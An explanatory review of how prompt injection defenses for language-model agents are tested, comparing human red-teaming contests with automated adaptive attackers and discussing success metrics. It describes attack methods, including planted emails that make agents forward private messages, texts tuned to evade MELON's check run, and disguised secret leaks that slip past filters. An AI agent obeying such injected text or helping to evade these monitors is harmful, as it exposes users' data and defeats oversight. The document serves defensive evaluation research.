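# Human red teamers as the test of prompt injection defenses

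## Prompt injection, defenses and the adaptive attacker

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text that makes a large language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put it first in its 2026 list for language-model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. It has ranked first since the list's first edition in 2023, according to *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026).

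Many defenses against prompt injection looked strong when their designers tested them but failed against people who took the time to study them. This raises the question of whether a defense should have to withstand human red teamers, people authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses, before anyone calls it strong.

Suppose the developer of an email assistant has told the model to answer only in English, and a user writes a message crafted to make it answer in French. This is direct prompt injection, and the user is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in material the model reads while working. For example, an honest user might ask for a summary of the morning's mail, which includes a newsletter containing a sentence that tells the assistant to star the newsletter. If the assistant adds the star, the newsletter's writer has carried out an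 indirect prompt injection.

A wrongly starred email does no harm, but an assistant that can star an email can often send or delete one too. A language model that acts through tools in this way is called an agent. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a planted email makes an agent built on Google's Gemini forward the user's private messages to the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake marketing email that makes the agent mark an urgent deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary.

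Prompt injection works because the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the emails all reach the model as one run of text, and current models, according to Shi and colleagues, do not perfectly separate instructions they should trust from data they should not. To test for this weakness, researchers write scenarios, each of which specifies a user's task, a place where the attacker can write, and the harmful action the attacker wants. A program then usually checks whether the agent took that action.

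### Four families of defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of defenses so far. The team, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities, attacked twelve defenses and sorted them into four families. Some of the twelve target jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of a model, but the families are the same for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

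The easiest defense is to add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the assistant reads "summarize my mail", then the mail, then "summarize my mail" again.

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign change the model itself. They use generated examples of injected text to train it to continue its original task when it encounters an injection. The aim is for this behavior to extend to attacks not included in the examples.

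A filter is a second, usually much smaller model that reads the main model's input or output and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Filters are easy to install because the main model doesn't change, but they raise false alarms. With no defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking jobs. Nasr and colleagues measured 39 percent with either of two filters, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard.

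Hidden checks depend on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model does not repeat the word, the text has presumably taken control. MELON runs the agent twice on the same material, and the second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize. Any tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the material, since the second run did not include the user's request.

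Some designers instead restrict what the agent can do. A "plan-then-execute" agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text, so a sentence in an email cannot add a new one. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their study because most of their attacks would have failed by construction, and because they considered the designs suitable for only a limited set of tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar evidence from more than 20,000 attacks, aimed at stored secrets, on nine defended set-ups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a check on outgoing text in ordinary application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The choice of attacker therefore matters most for defenses that rely on a model's judgment, where a better-worded attack may succeed after a worse one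 has failed.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a text written before the defense was known and reused unchanged. AgentDojo includes one that presents the attacker's goal as an important notice the agent should deal with first. If a defense stops it, the tester learns that this particular text fails. An adaptive attacker changes the text in response to how the defense works and reacts.

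Attacks that adapt can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Damianakis and Psounis tested AgentDojo's fixed injection text against Qwen3.6-35B, a freely downloadable model, and it succeeded in 10.4 percent of about 950 scenarios. When a program started with the same text and rewrote it after each failure, up to about 600 times per scenario, the attack succeeded in 68.2 percent.

The fixed text broke 4 of 97 scenarios against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and the most successful adaptive program broke 6. Haiku 5.5 may be hard to attack, or the program may not have been good enough, and the result is consistent with either explanation. A low number is evidence about the defense only to the extent that the attacker was strong.

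### The loop that adaptive attackers share

Nasr and colleagues describe every adaptive attack as a loop of four steps: propose a text, score the result, select the most promising attempts, and update the method before proposing again. In their contest, people carried out this loop on a web page. A competitor submitted a text and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they appeared, until the software reported whether the attack had worked. The competitor then altered the best texts or switched to a new idea.

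Their search algorithm went through the same steps without a person. A language model proposed eight new texts at a time. The program placed each in the scenario and ran the agent, and a second model rated the outcome from 1 to 10 and commented on it. A database kept the best text of each kind, sorted by length and variety. The program showed the first model a selection of old attempts with their ratings, and the model wrote the next eight. The search stopped after at most 800 queries per scenario, where a query is one trial of an attack text against the defended system.

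A program has the most trouble with scoring its attempts. If its only feedback is that an attempt failed, it cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless one, which is why the search needed a second model to grade failures. Grades can also mislead. An attacker model that the team trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, but this revealed nothing about the defense. A person who reads the agent's reply can often see what went wrong, but works more slowly and makes fewer attempts.

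An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute how each change to the text would shift the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the output, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to its words, but more often without them. Human red teamers work from the words alone. An automated attack can use any of these kinds of access, though few outsiders get white-box access to a commercial model.

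What the attacker knows about the case matters as much as access to the model. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the private data in advance and must write a text that works on many users. Participants in the contest of Dziemian and colleagues saw the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, so the organizers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model trained at OpenAI that may alter one tool result or a few unimportant files and usually sees the user's latest message.

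Knowing how a defense works can help an attacker defeat it. Against MELON, with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the search algorithm of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios without being told how the defense worked. Once it had the details of the second run that MELON uses as a check, it found texts that had a different effect in that run, and it succeeded in 95 percent. Computer security has long assumed that the attacker knows the design, and MELON's loss of protection once its published design was known is a good argument for testing prompt injection defenses under the same assumption.

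### Why people disagree about the attacker

In computer security, the best attacks come from skilled people. They use tools to watch network traffic or launch known exploits, but they usually come up with the new ideas themselves. Programs alone do better only when the attack is a simple search, such as guessing passwords.

Research on image classifiers led to the opposite conclusion. An adversarial example is a slightly altered picture that a classifier mislabels. An algorithm can find one with little compute by calculating which change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, taking a small step in that direction and repeating. People altering pictures by hand do far worse. So people wrote attack code for a particular defense, and the code broke it.

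When language models arrived, many of the same researchers tested them with the methods used on image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues blame this for the weak evaluations that followed. These methods suit text poorly because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, and a small change of wording can change the model's behavior unpredictably. One well-known algorithm takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune an ending of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Meanwhile, ordinary users were breaking the same models by trial and error. Testers who found the algorithms slow and unreliable often fell back on fixed lists of old attacks.

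Few specialists now defend testing with fixed lists of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis report general agreement that a test needs adaptive attackers, but which adaptive attacker to trust is still an open question. Nasr and colleagues argued in 2025 that people were still the most effective, having collectively broken every scenario in a direct comparison with the search algorithm. By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues had reported a trained AI attacker that found more working attacks than human red teamers.

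People who test defenses also disagree about what a test is for, so they need different measures. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defense can be broken at all, so they give the attacker generous resources. Developers who expect never to eliminate prompt injection want to know how much effort an attack takes.

### Three ways of counting

The per-attempt success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts. Scenario coverage is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Queries to first success is the number of attempts an attacker needed before one succeeded, usually reported as a median or average over scenarios.

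In a hypothetical test of two defenses for the email assistant, attackers try each defense 100 times in each of ten scenarios, for a total of 1,000 attempts per defense. They repeatedly get through defense A in two scenarios, and they occasionally get through defense B in nearly all ten.

| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 60 of 1,000 | 16 of 1,000 |
| Per-attempt success rate | 6% | 1.6% |
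| Scenarios broken | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Scenario coverage | 20% | 80% |
| Median queries to first success, broken scenarios only | 3 | 40 |

Attackers succeed almost four times as often per attempt against A as against B, but they break four times as many scenarios in B. The median to first success also favors B, but only because it leaves out A's eight unbroken scenarios, which have no first success. An operator whose attackers get one try each might prefer B, but A is the better choice against an attacker who can come back a hundred times.

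The number of queries to first success should be reported together with scenario coverage, because the two can point in opposite directions. When Nasr and colleagues added prompt sandwiching to GPT-5 Mini, the search algorithm's scenario coverage fell from 75 to 69 percent, which suggests that the defense helped modestly. But the median number of queries to first success also fell, from 58 to 38, which suggests that it made attacks easier. *IterInject* (2026) reports both measures. Its attacks broke 86 of 248 cases against GLM-5.1, with the first success at attempt 6.2 on average, and 237 of 248 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the first success at attempt 1.6 on average.

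Scenario coverage is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces figures showing that attackers had a 0.2 percent chance of breaking Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0 percent chance within 15. If the 15 attempts were independent, the second figure would be close to 3 percent, so the successes probably cluster in the same few cases.

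When people do the attacking in an open contest, a low per-attempt success rate may reflect the participants more than the defense. They choose where to spend their time, and beginners and people who resubmit the same text add failures to the total.

Papers do not use the names of these metrics consistently. Dziemian and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean successes divided by attempts, while Wallace and colleagues use it to mean the share of cases with at least one success. Damianakis and Psounis use "coverage" to mean the share of attack techniques that worked at least once, which is different from scenario coverage.

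### What a reference attacker must be

A reference attacker is one whose failure to break a defense counts as evidence that the defense is strong. It has to be strong, affordable and repeatable, so human red teamers have to be judged on all three.

The first requirement for an attacker used to test a defense is strength, because a weak attacker's failure is uninformative. No test can prove that a defense will hold, so the most a tester can report is that an honest, well-resourced attempt failed. Testers can't check directly whether an attacker would have found every hole, but they can run several attackers on the same scenarios and see whether any succeeds where the one being evaluated failed.

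An attacker is affordable if a developer can pay to use it each time the model or the defense changes. Google DeepMind continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, according to Shi and colleagues, and it is hard to imagine a crowd of experts keeping that schedule. Automated attacks can also be too expensive. Damianakis and Psounis left the strongest commercial models out of their comparison because running four automated attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

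A test is repeatable if a second team, or the same team six months later, would get a similar result on the same defense. If a test isn't repeatable, a better score for a new version might only mean that the attackers did worse that time. Fixed attack lists are highly repeatable and cost almost nothing, which explains much of their popularity, but they are weak tests. Automated attackers are less repeatable than they look. Nasr and colleagues found high variance between runs of their own search algorithm, and expected it to do significantly better with several independent tries at each scenario.

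## People and a search algorithm against the same defenses

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of people and programs as jailbreak attackers. Experienced red teamers each had up to 30 minutes to talk Meta's Llama 3 8B into giving a forbidden answer. If one person got only part of the answer, a second started again without seeing the earlier attempt. Six automated attacks tried the same 240 requests on the same model behind the same defenses. Against the three defenses tested with both kinds of attacker, people succeeded on 51.7, 75.4 and 87.9 percent of the requests. The automated attacks succeeded on 8.3, 10.0 and 68.3 percent, even though a request counted as broken if any one of the six succeeded.

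Besides their skill, the people had the advantage of being able to spread an attack over several messages, while each program had to fit it into one. Li and colleagues urged caution in comparing the figures. Programs can now attack through conversation too. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested a language model that reads the defended model's earlier replies and changes its approach from round to round. When they counted only its opening message, it succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to persuade another agent, over a conversation, that it must retrieve sensitive internal data. Part of the gap that Li and colleagues measured was therefore due to the limits of the programs used in 2024.

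In 2025 Nasr and colleagues had both people and a search algorithm write text that AgentDojo's software placed in the material an agent would read. The figures below come from the October 2025 version of their paper. A later version is on the program of the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium.

### The defenses that only programs attacked

Eight of the twelve defenses in the study protect agents, so the team could test them in AgentDojo. They are spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, Meta-SecAlign, MELON and four filters: Protect AI's detector, PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. The other four are for jailbreaks or simpler text tasks, and the team tested them only with automated attacks.

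The team attacked those four defenses mostly with a model it trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. In each of five rounds per session, it proposed a text, then read the defended system's reply and a score. After 32 sessions on a case, training adjusted the attacker toward whatever had scored best.

This broke Circuit Breakers, a method of training a model to resist jailbreaks, in every case of a standard jailbreak test. Data Sentinel, the check that relies on a secret word, also failed. The team gave the defended model one task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and the attacker had to make it detect spam instead without setting off the check. The model performed the attacker's task with more than 80 percent accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defense. The attacker's early texts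 all failed, but midway through training it found a few that got partway past the check and quickly improved them.

These results show that an attacker built for published defenses can defeat them. No people took part, so the results give no evidence on whether people would have done better or worse.

### What the search algorithm broke

The evidence on people comes from AgentDojo. The team ran its search algorithm, which proposes eight texts at a time and keeps the best, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the office, chat and travel tasks. The team left out the banking tasks because it considered them less realistic. It tested four models as the agent, including Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a defense. Each model ran with no added defense and with each of seven added defenses, for a total of 32 combinations. The search broke more than 80 percent of the scenarios in 22 of those combinations.

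The results for two of the models show how much the choice of attacker matters. The fixed text is AgentDojo's "important instruction" attack.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
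| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios against undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the fixed text failed in every scenario, with or without a defense. A tester who had only the fixed text could not have ranked the seven defenses and might have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed none of them. Against Meta-SecAlign, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent, and the search raised it to 96 percent.

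Some defenses still did better than others. PIGuard lowered the search's scenario coverage on all four models, by between 26 and 39 percentage points. However, a GPT-5 Mini agent completed only 54 percent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 72 percent without it. Protect AI's detector appears to have made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, but the figures with and without the detector cover different scenarios. The detector sometimes misclassified the secret that the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and blanked it out, and the team dropped those scenarios from its count.

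The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. It tried encodings, other languages, unusual file formats and texts disguised as system logs. On a quick look, the team noticed no strategy that was new to the literature or the internet. Running the search longer would therefore probably have added little. Restarting it or using an attacker with different ideas might have added more.

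*Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) objects that the attacker in this study is "largely theoretical", because it has full knowledge of the defense and access to the model's internals. The objection has some merit. The study's team computed gradients against one jailbreak defense, which requires the model's weights. When attacking filters, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which few real attackers would see. But the search didn't need the weights of the agent's model, and the people in the contest had even less information.

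The same critics also built a much cheaper attacker, a program called AutoDojo that receives only a success or failure result for each attempt. Its success rates were well above those of fixed attack texts against nearly all of the nine defenses they tried. Against one filter that had stopped every fixed attack, AutoDojo succeeded 28 percent of the time. A weak adaptive attacker can therefore expose a defense that only recognizes old texts, but measuring how much protection the defense still provides takes a stronger attacker. The contest tested whether people could be that stronger attacker.

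### What competitors saw and did

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. The organizers used five defenses and ten model settings, counting the same model with more or less reasoning as separate settings. Each challenge combined a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Competitors could read both, then write an attack text and watch the agent respond.

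The red teamers did not know which model they were attacking, because the organizers had given the models pseudonyms. They also did not know that a defense might be present, so if a filter blocked their text, they might have blamed the wording or the model. Nasr and colleagues recommend that future tests give people the details of every defense in the system.

A successful text earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest working text on each challenge earned a bonus. Competitors could therefore gain by shortening a winning text and submitting it again. The scoring gave the organizers a large and varied collection of attacks, but it also drew effort toward challenges that people had already beaten.

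AgentDojo's software scored the attempts automatically. A competitor's text earned points only if it made the agent carry out the attacker's action and still finish the user's own task, which a real attacker might prefer in order to stay unnoticed. The search algorithm only had to make the agent carry out the attacker's action, and for the main comparison the team applied this easier standard to people as well. The automatic scoring was sometimes wrong, so competitors could appeal to human judges.

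### The 29 scenarios that both attacked

The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. A scenario here is one combination of user's task, attacker's goal, model and defense. Three competitors tried all 29.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All competitors together | 100% |
| Best of the three who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Search algorithm, one run of up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
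| The other two who tried every scenario | Less than the search |

The firmest finding is that the search broke 20 of 29 scenarios (69 percent), while people broke all of them. A developer who had relied on the search alone would have recorded nine failed attacks, but in each of those cases somebody found a text that worked. This finding holds even if the contest was unfair to the program, because a working attack proves that the defense can fail, so this search, run once, should not be the only test of a defense.

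There is little evidence on whether individual people are better attackers than the search. The best competitor's success rate of 75 percent doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 29 scenarios, but 22 would be 75.9 percent, so that person probably broke two more than the search did. A second run of the search could easily have closed that gap, since the team reports that its results varied a lot from run to run. The other two people who attempted every scenario broke fewer than the search, and three volunteers persistent enough to finish a contest are hardly typical of the rest.

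The collective result depends heavily on the number of people. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking a given scenario, any one of them will almost certainly fail, but together 400 of them have a 98 percent chance of breaking it. Real competitors know many of the same tricks, so their chances are not independent and adding people helps less than this. A large enough group of mediocre attackers can still reach a 100 percent success rate.

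The program ran only once on each scenario. If one run of a search breaks a scenario 30 percent of the time, at least one of five independent runs would break it about 83 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues did not report how many of the nine remaining scenarios repeated runs would have broken.

They also found people more efficient. The best participant needed as few as 50 queries, while the search used up to 800 and reached only a 69 percent success rate. But the figure of 50 leaves out everyone else's failed attempts. If 200 people had each tried 50 texts before one of them succeeded, the crowd would have used 10,000 queries.

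The published figures allow a rough guess at the crowd's effort. The team counted 69 successful human attacks against MELON and reported a per-attempt success rate for each of the six model settings that people attacked with MELON in place. If people spread their submissions evenly over the six, they made about 1,100 per setting, not far above the search program's 800 queries. The true numbers could be quite different, since people choose where to spend their time. If the guess is roughly right, the crowd's advantage came less from the number of texts than from hundreds of people starting in different places, which also fits with the search leveling off early.

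Several conditions favored the program. When attacking a filter, it received the filter's confidence score, while competitors did not know the filter existed. Competitors also had to aim for the harder goal of completing both tasks, and the points system rewarded them for shortening texts on challenges they had already solved. Individual competitors would probably have done better without these handicaps, but nobody can say by how much. The team notes that the comparison with individuals would be more reliable if every person had made the same number of attempts on each scenario.

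The 29 scenarios also cover only a handful of distinct tasks, while the search by itself had been tested on 80. The organizers chose one task pair for each defense and reused it across models. If one of the reused tasks happened to be easy to hijack, it would count as a human success several times.

### Success rates with and without a defense

The organizers ran each task pair with and without the defense and calculated the per-attempt success rate for six model settings in each version. Comparing the two versions is a natural way to look for a defense's effect on human attackers. The table shows how often the rate rose or fell with the defense, and the largest change in each direction.

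| Defense | Rate rose | Rate fell | No change | Largest change, without defense to with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 1 | 5 | 0 | 11.1% to 0.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking) |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9.3% to 23.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Prompt sandwiching | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5.3% to 12.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking) |
| Spotlighting | 4 | 2 | 0 | 28.8% to 43.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Protect AI's detector | 4 | 0 | 2 | 12.8% to 32.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking) |

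Attackers did better against the defended version in 17 of the 30 comparisons. Taken at face value, this would mean most of these defenses helped the attacker.

Adding PromptGuard can't raise a text's chance of success, because a filter can only block a text or let it through. The rise from 9.3 to 23.8 percent must therefore come from differences in who attacked each version and what they submitted.

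The contest's rules suggest how such differences could arise. Both versions used the same tasks, so someone who had found a working text in the undefended version could paste it into the defended one. The scoring also rewarded shorter texts, and each one that worked counted as another success, so one competitor trimming a text 50 times could add up to 50 successes. Beginners may also have collected most of their failures in whichever challenge they opened first. The tables do not show the order in which people took the challenges, so there is no way to tell which of these effects was largest.

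Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are less clear-cut because they change what the model reads, and a clumsy change could make it easier to fool. The search results give little support to that idea. On GPT-5 Mini, the search did worse against both defenses than against the undefended model, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro it broke nearly everything in all three conditions. The model-by-model search results leave out Gemini 2.5 Flash, where people's success rose most, so the defenses may have made that model easier to fool. The more likely explanation is again the mix of people and submissions.

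MELON is the only defense that seems to have protected against the human red teamers. The attack success rate fell in all four Gemini settings, in one case by a factor of almost 28. This fits how MELON works, since an ordinary injection triggers the same tool call in both of the agent's runs, and MELON flags it.

A competitor who knew about MELON's second run could have written a text that behaved differently in it, as the search did when it had the details of the defense. The competitors did not know, so the drop in their success rate from 11.1 to 0.4 percent measures MELON's protection against attackers who are unaware of it, not its resistance to people who have studied it. Even this protection did not extend to every model. With GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, people succeeded slightly more often with MELON (2.4 percent) than without it (1.9 percent).

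The tables also can't be used to rank the defenses against each other, because each defense had its own pair of tasks. With no defense, people's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 2.7 percent on the tasks chosen for MELON and 28.8 percent on those chosen for spotlighting. A tenfold difference between tasks could hide most differences between defenses.

PIGuard, Model Armor and Meta-SecAlign are among the filters and trained models that people attacked, but they do not appear in these tables, and the team gives no comparison with and without the defense for any of them. It reports hundreds of successful human attacks across the filters as a group. The lack of a separate result for PIGuard is frustrating because it held up best against the search, and measuring how people fared against it would have been the most informative result of the contest.

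### The cells that read 0.0 percent

Five entries in the tables give a success rate of 0.0 percent. One is for Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking, behind MELON. The others are for GPT-5 at low and medium reasoning, with and without Protect AI's detector. But Nasr and colleagues write that competitors defeated every challenge in the study. Both can be true only if the 0.0 percent entries do not mean that every attack failed.

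Rounding is the simplest candidate explanation. A rate below 0.05 percent prints as 0.0, so a single success among more than 2,000 submissions would not show. This is possible but somewhat unlikely, because each model setting behind MELON received an estimated 1,100 submissions. The Gemini 2.5 Pro challenge would have needed about twice that many, which could happen because people keep trying at a challenge they have not solved. But the same would have to be true of each of the four GPT-5 entries.

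The two statements may also define success differently. The contest's scoring required the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, while the main results require only the attacker's. If the tables follow the contest's scoring, an attack that hijacked the agent but kept it from finishing the user's task would count as a success in the main results and a failure in the tables.

The unclear meaning of "challenge" adds to the doubt. The paper counts 40 challenges, but the tables contain 60 combinations of model, task and defense setting, so a challenge can't be the same as a table entry. Competitors may have defeated every challenge in some broader sense without breaking every entry.

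The tables give rates without the number of successes and submissions behind them, so for these five entries, the claim that people broke everything rests on the team's general statement. Four of the five involve GPT-5 on one travel task, where people did no better against the undefended model than against the defended one. The difficulty there came from the model or the task, not the filter.

### Why agents with a fixed plan were left out

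Nasr and colleagues left plan-then-execute designs out of the study, including Tool Filter, IPIGuard and CaMeL. CaMeL uses only the user's request to decide which steps the agent will take and how information will pass between them. Outside data can then fill in values, but it can't change the sequence of steps.

If such an agent is summarizing mail and one message tells it to forward everything to a stranger, it won't do so, however persuasive the wording, because its plan has no forwarding step. In most of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios, therefore, neither a program nor a person could gain anything by writing a better text, and both would have success rates near zero.

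This is a sensible reason to leave the designs out of a contest about wording, but it limits what the contest can show. The defenses tested all let a model decide what to do about suspicious text, and people broke every scenario. That result does not extend to CaMeL, and applying the 100 percent figure to all prompt injection defenses would overestimate the attacker.

The team's other reason was that fixed plans suit only a limited range of tasks. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* sorts users' requests by how much they leave open, which helps show where that limit lies. A request to pay a stated amount to a stated account leaves nothing open. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in an attached file, the agent has to get the amount and the account from the file. In the most open requests, the user asks the agent to follow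 the instructions in a message, so the agent can't fix a plan until it has read the message.

Ordinary defenses are also weakest on requests of that last kind, where the user asks the agent to follow a message. AutoDojo got past one filter 28 percent of the time overall, but 64 percent of the time on these requests. The attacker's text can pass as an ordinary part of the message, so it doesn't have to look like an attack. A fixed plan would avoid the problem only by refusing such requests or handling them some other way.

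Nasr and colleagues suggest that anyone testing these designs choose scenarios where outside data has some legitimate influence on what the agent does. An attacker can still try to exploit that influence, and a person and a program could again get different results.

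## Contests against defenses built by the organizers

The people who attacked AgentDojo scenarios did not know that a defense might be present. In other contests, entrants knew a defense was there and earned points for getting past it, so every success counts directly against that defense.

### Password games

The early contests tested whether a chatbot could keep a secret. In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Lakera wrote the defenses, a mix of instructions to the model and filters. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of players' attacks, found that limiting the chatbot to a narrow subject, stacking several defenses, and using adaptive defenses gave a better balance of security and usefulness.

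The organizers of HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest with ten levels, also wrote their own defenses. According to Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, entrants got a brief description of the defense and one message to make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its job, such as translating a sentence. In the online game described in *Tensor Trust* (2023), the players wrote the defenses. Each player gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a secret access code and instructions for guarding it, and other players tried to get in without seeing either. Many of their attacks also worked on other models.

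Debenedetti's team ran its contest at SaTML 2024, an academic conference on machine learning security, and the entrants again wrote the defenses. Each defense protected a six-character secret in the instructions of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, and could combine a prompt, a short Python program and a second model that edited the output. The organizers tested whether the defended model could still answer ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of 72 submissions.

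Attackers could question every defense as often as they liked while it guarded a practice secret, but for the real secret they had ten guesses and lost points for each conversation. They broke all 44 defenses at least once, although only 4 percent of the 137,063 recorded conversations succeeded. The best defenses planted decoy secrets, and the best attackers learned to recognize the decoys and told the model to ignore them. Some attackers checked guesses by including them in messages, because the chatbot answered differently when a message contained the true secret.

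Six of the seven best defenses used Llama 2, even though one of the winning teams found GPT-3.5 much better at following the defender's instructions. It was harder to get GPT-3.5 to reveal the secret, but when an attack worked, the model could also follow complicated directions for disguising the secret, so the filters missed it. Llama 2 revealed the secret more easily but usually printed something close to the original, which a filter could catch.

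### An email assistant with disclosed defenses

In LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft ran with academic partners from December 2024 to February 2025, entrants attacked an email assistant instead of trying to extract a password. In each attack, the entrant sent one email to a user who had asked the assistant only to summarize or search the inbox. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a message the user never requested, with the address and content the organizers specified.

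*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of difficulty. On level 1, the assistant summarizes two emails and reads the attacker's last. On level 2, it summarizes ten, with the attacker's in the middle. On level 3, the user asks about a project and a search program picks the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker's email has to look relevant enough to be picked. Level 4 works the same way, but the assistant must also find a profit forecast in another email and put it in the message it sends.

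The organizers deployed four defenses, first separately and then all together:

- **Spotlighting** added its usual markers and instructions, and also replaced the spaces in the emails with a random string.
- **Prompt Shield** is Microsoft's commercial filter, a text classifier trained on private data.
- **TaskTracker** compares the model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails, and flags a shift away from the user's task.
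- **The LLM judge** is a language model with instructions to read the emails and flag injections.

The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, a freely downloadable Microsoft model, or GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to prioritize instructions from developers and users over other text. Four levels, five defense settings and two models made 40 combinations.

The contest drew 621 registered participants and 370,724 emails. Microsoft counted 224 teams when it announced the winners, while the later paper reports 292. The organizers told entrants how each defense worked, pointed them to published papers, and did not penalize failed attempts. They withheld the assistant's instructions, the exact markers spotlighting used, and the exact name of the email tool.

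The organizers also withheld the assistant's replies. After each attempt, the entrant saw only five yes-or-no results: whether the search had picked the email, whether the email had escaped detection, whether the assistant had called the email tool, whether the address was right, and whether the content was right.

### Teams against texts

About 3,000 emails, fewer than 1 percent, passed every stage. Another 21,400 made the assistant send exactly the message the attack required, but a filter had flagged them. The filters therefore stopped about seven of every eight emails that would otherwise have worked.

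Emails that got past the filters were less likely to control the assistant. It called the tool for about 4 percent of the undetected emails and 19 percent of the detected ones. Some undetected emails were harmless tests of the system, which lowers the first figure. But wording blunt enough to control a model is probably also easier to recognize as an attack, so an attacker has to give up some control over the model to avoid detection.

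Abdelnabi and colleagues ranked the defenses by the share of teams that eventually succeeded among those that tried a combination, which counts each team only once. They chose this over the per-attempt success rate because teams often worked on one combination for a long time and then carried the result over to others. The table gives this share for level 4 with GPT-4o-mini. It also gives the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success, across all levels, and the share of attacks that each filter detected when the organizers replayed them after the contest.

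| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Attacks detected in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported | not a filter |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 16.6% | not reported | 99.8% (filters only) |

The LLM judge detected 99.4 percent of the replayed attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that faced it on this level got past it. Both figures can be right because the replayed attacks included thousands of emails aimed at other defenses, while a team facing the judge could keep trying until it found one of the rare texts the judge missed. A detection rate measured on collected texts can therefore greatly overstate protection against people who keep trying.

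The judge did make attackers work harder. However, the average of 506 attempts has a standard deviation of 948, so a few very persistent teams account for much of it, and it leaves out the teams that gave up. It is still large compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues gave their search algorithm. Some of the teams that beat the judge would have failed in a test limited to 100 attempts.

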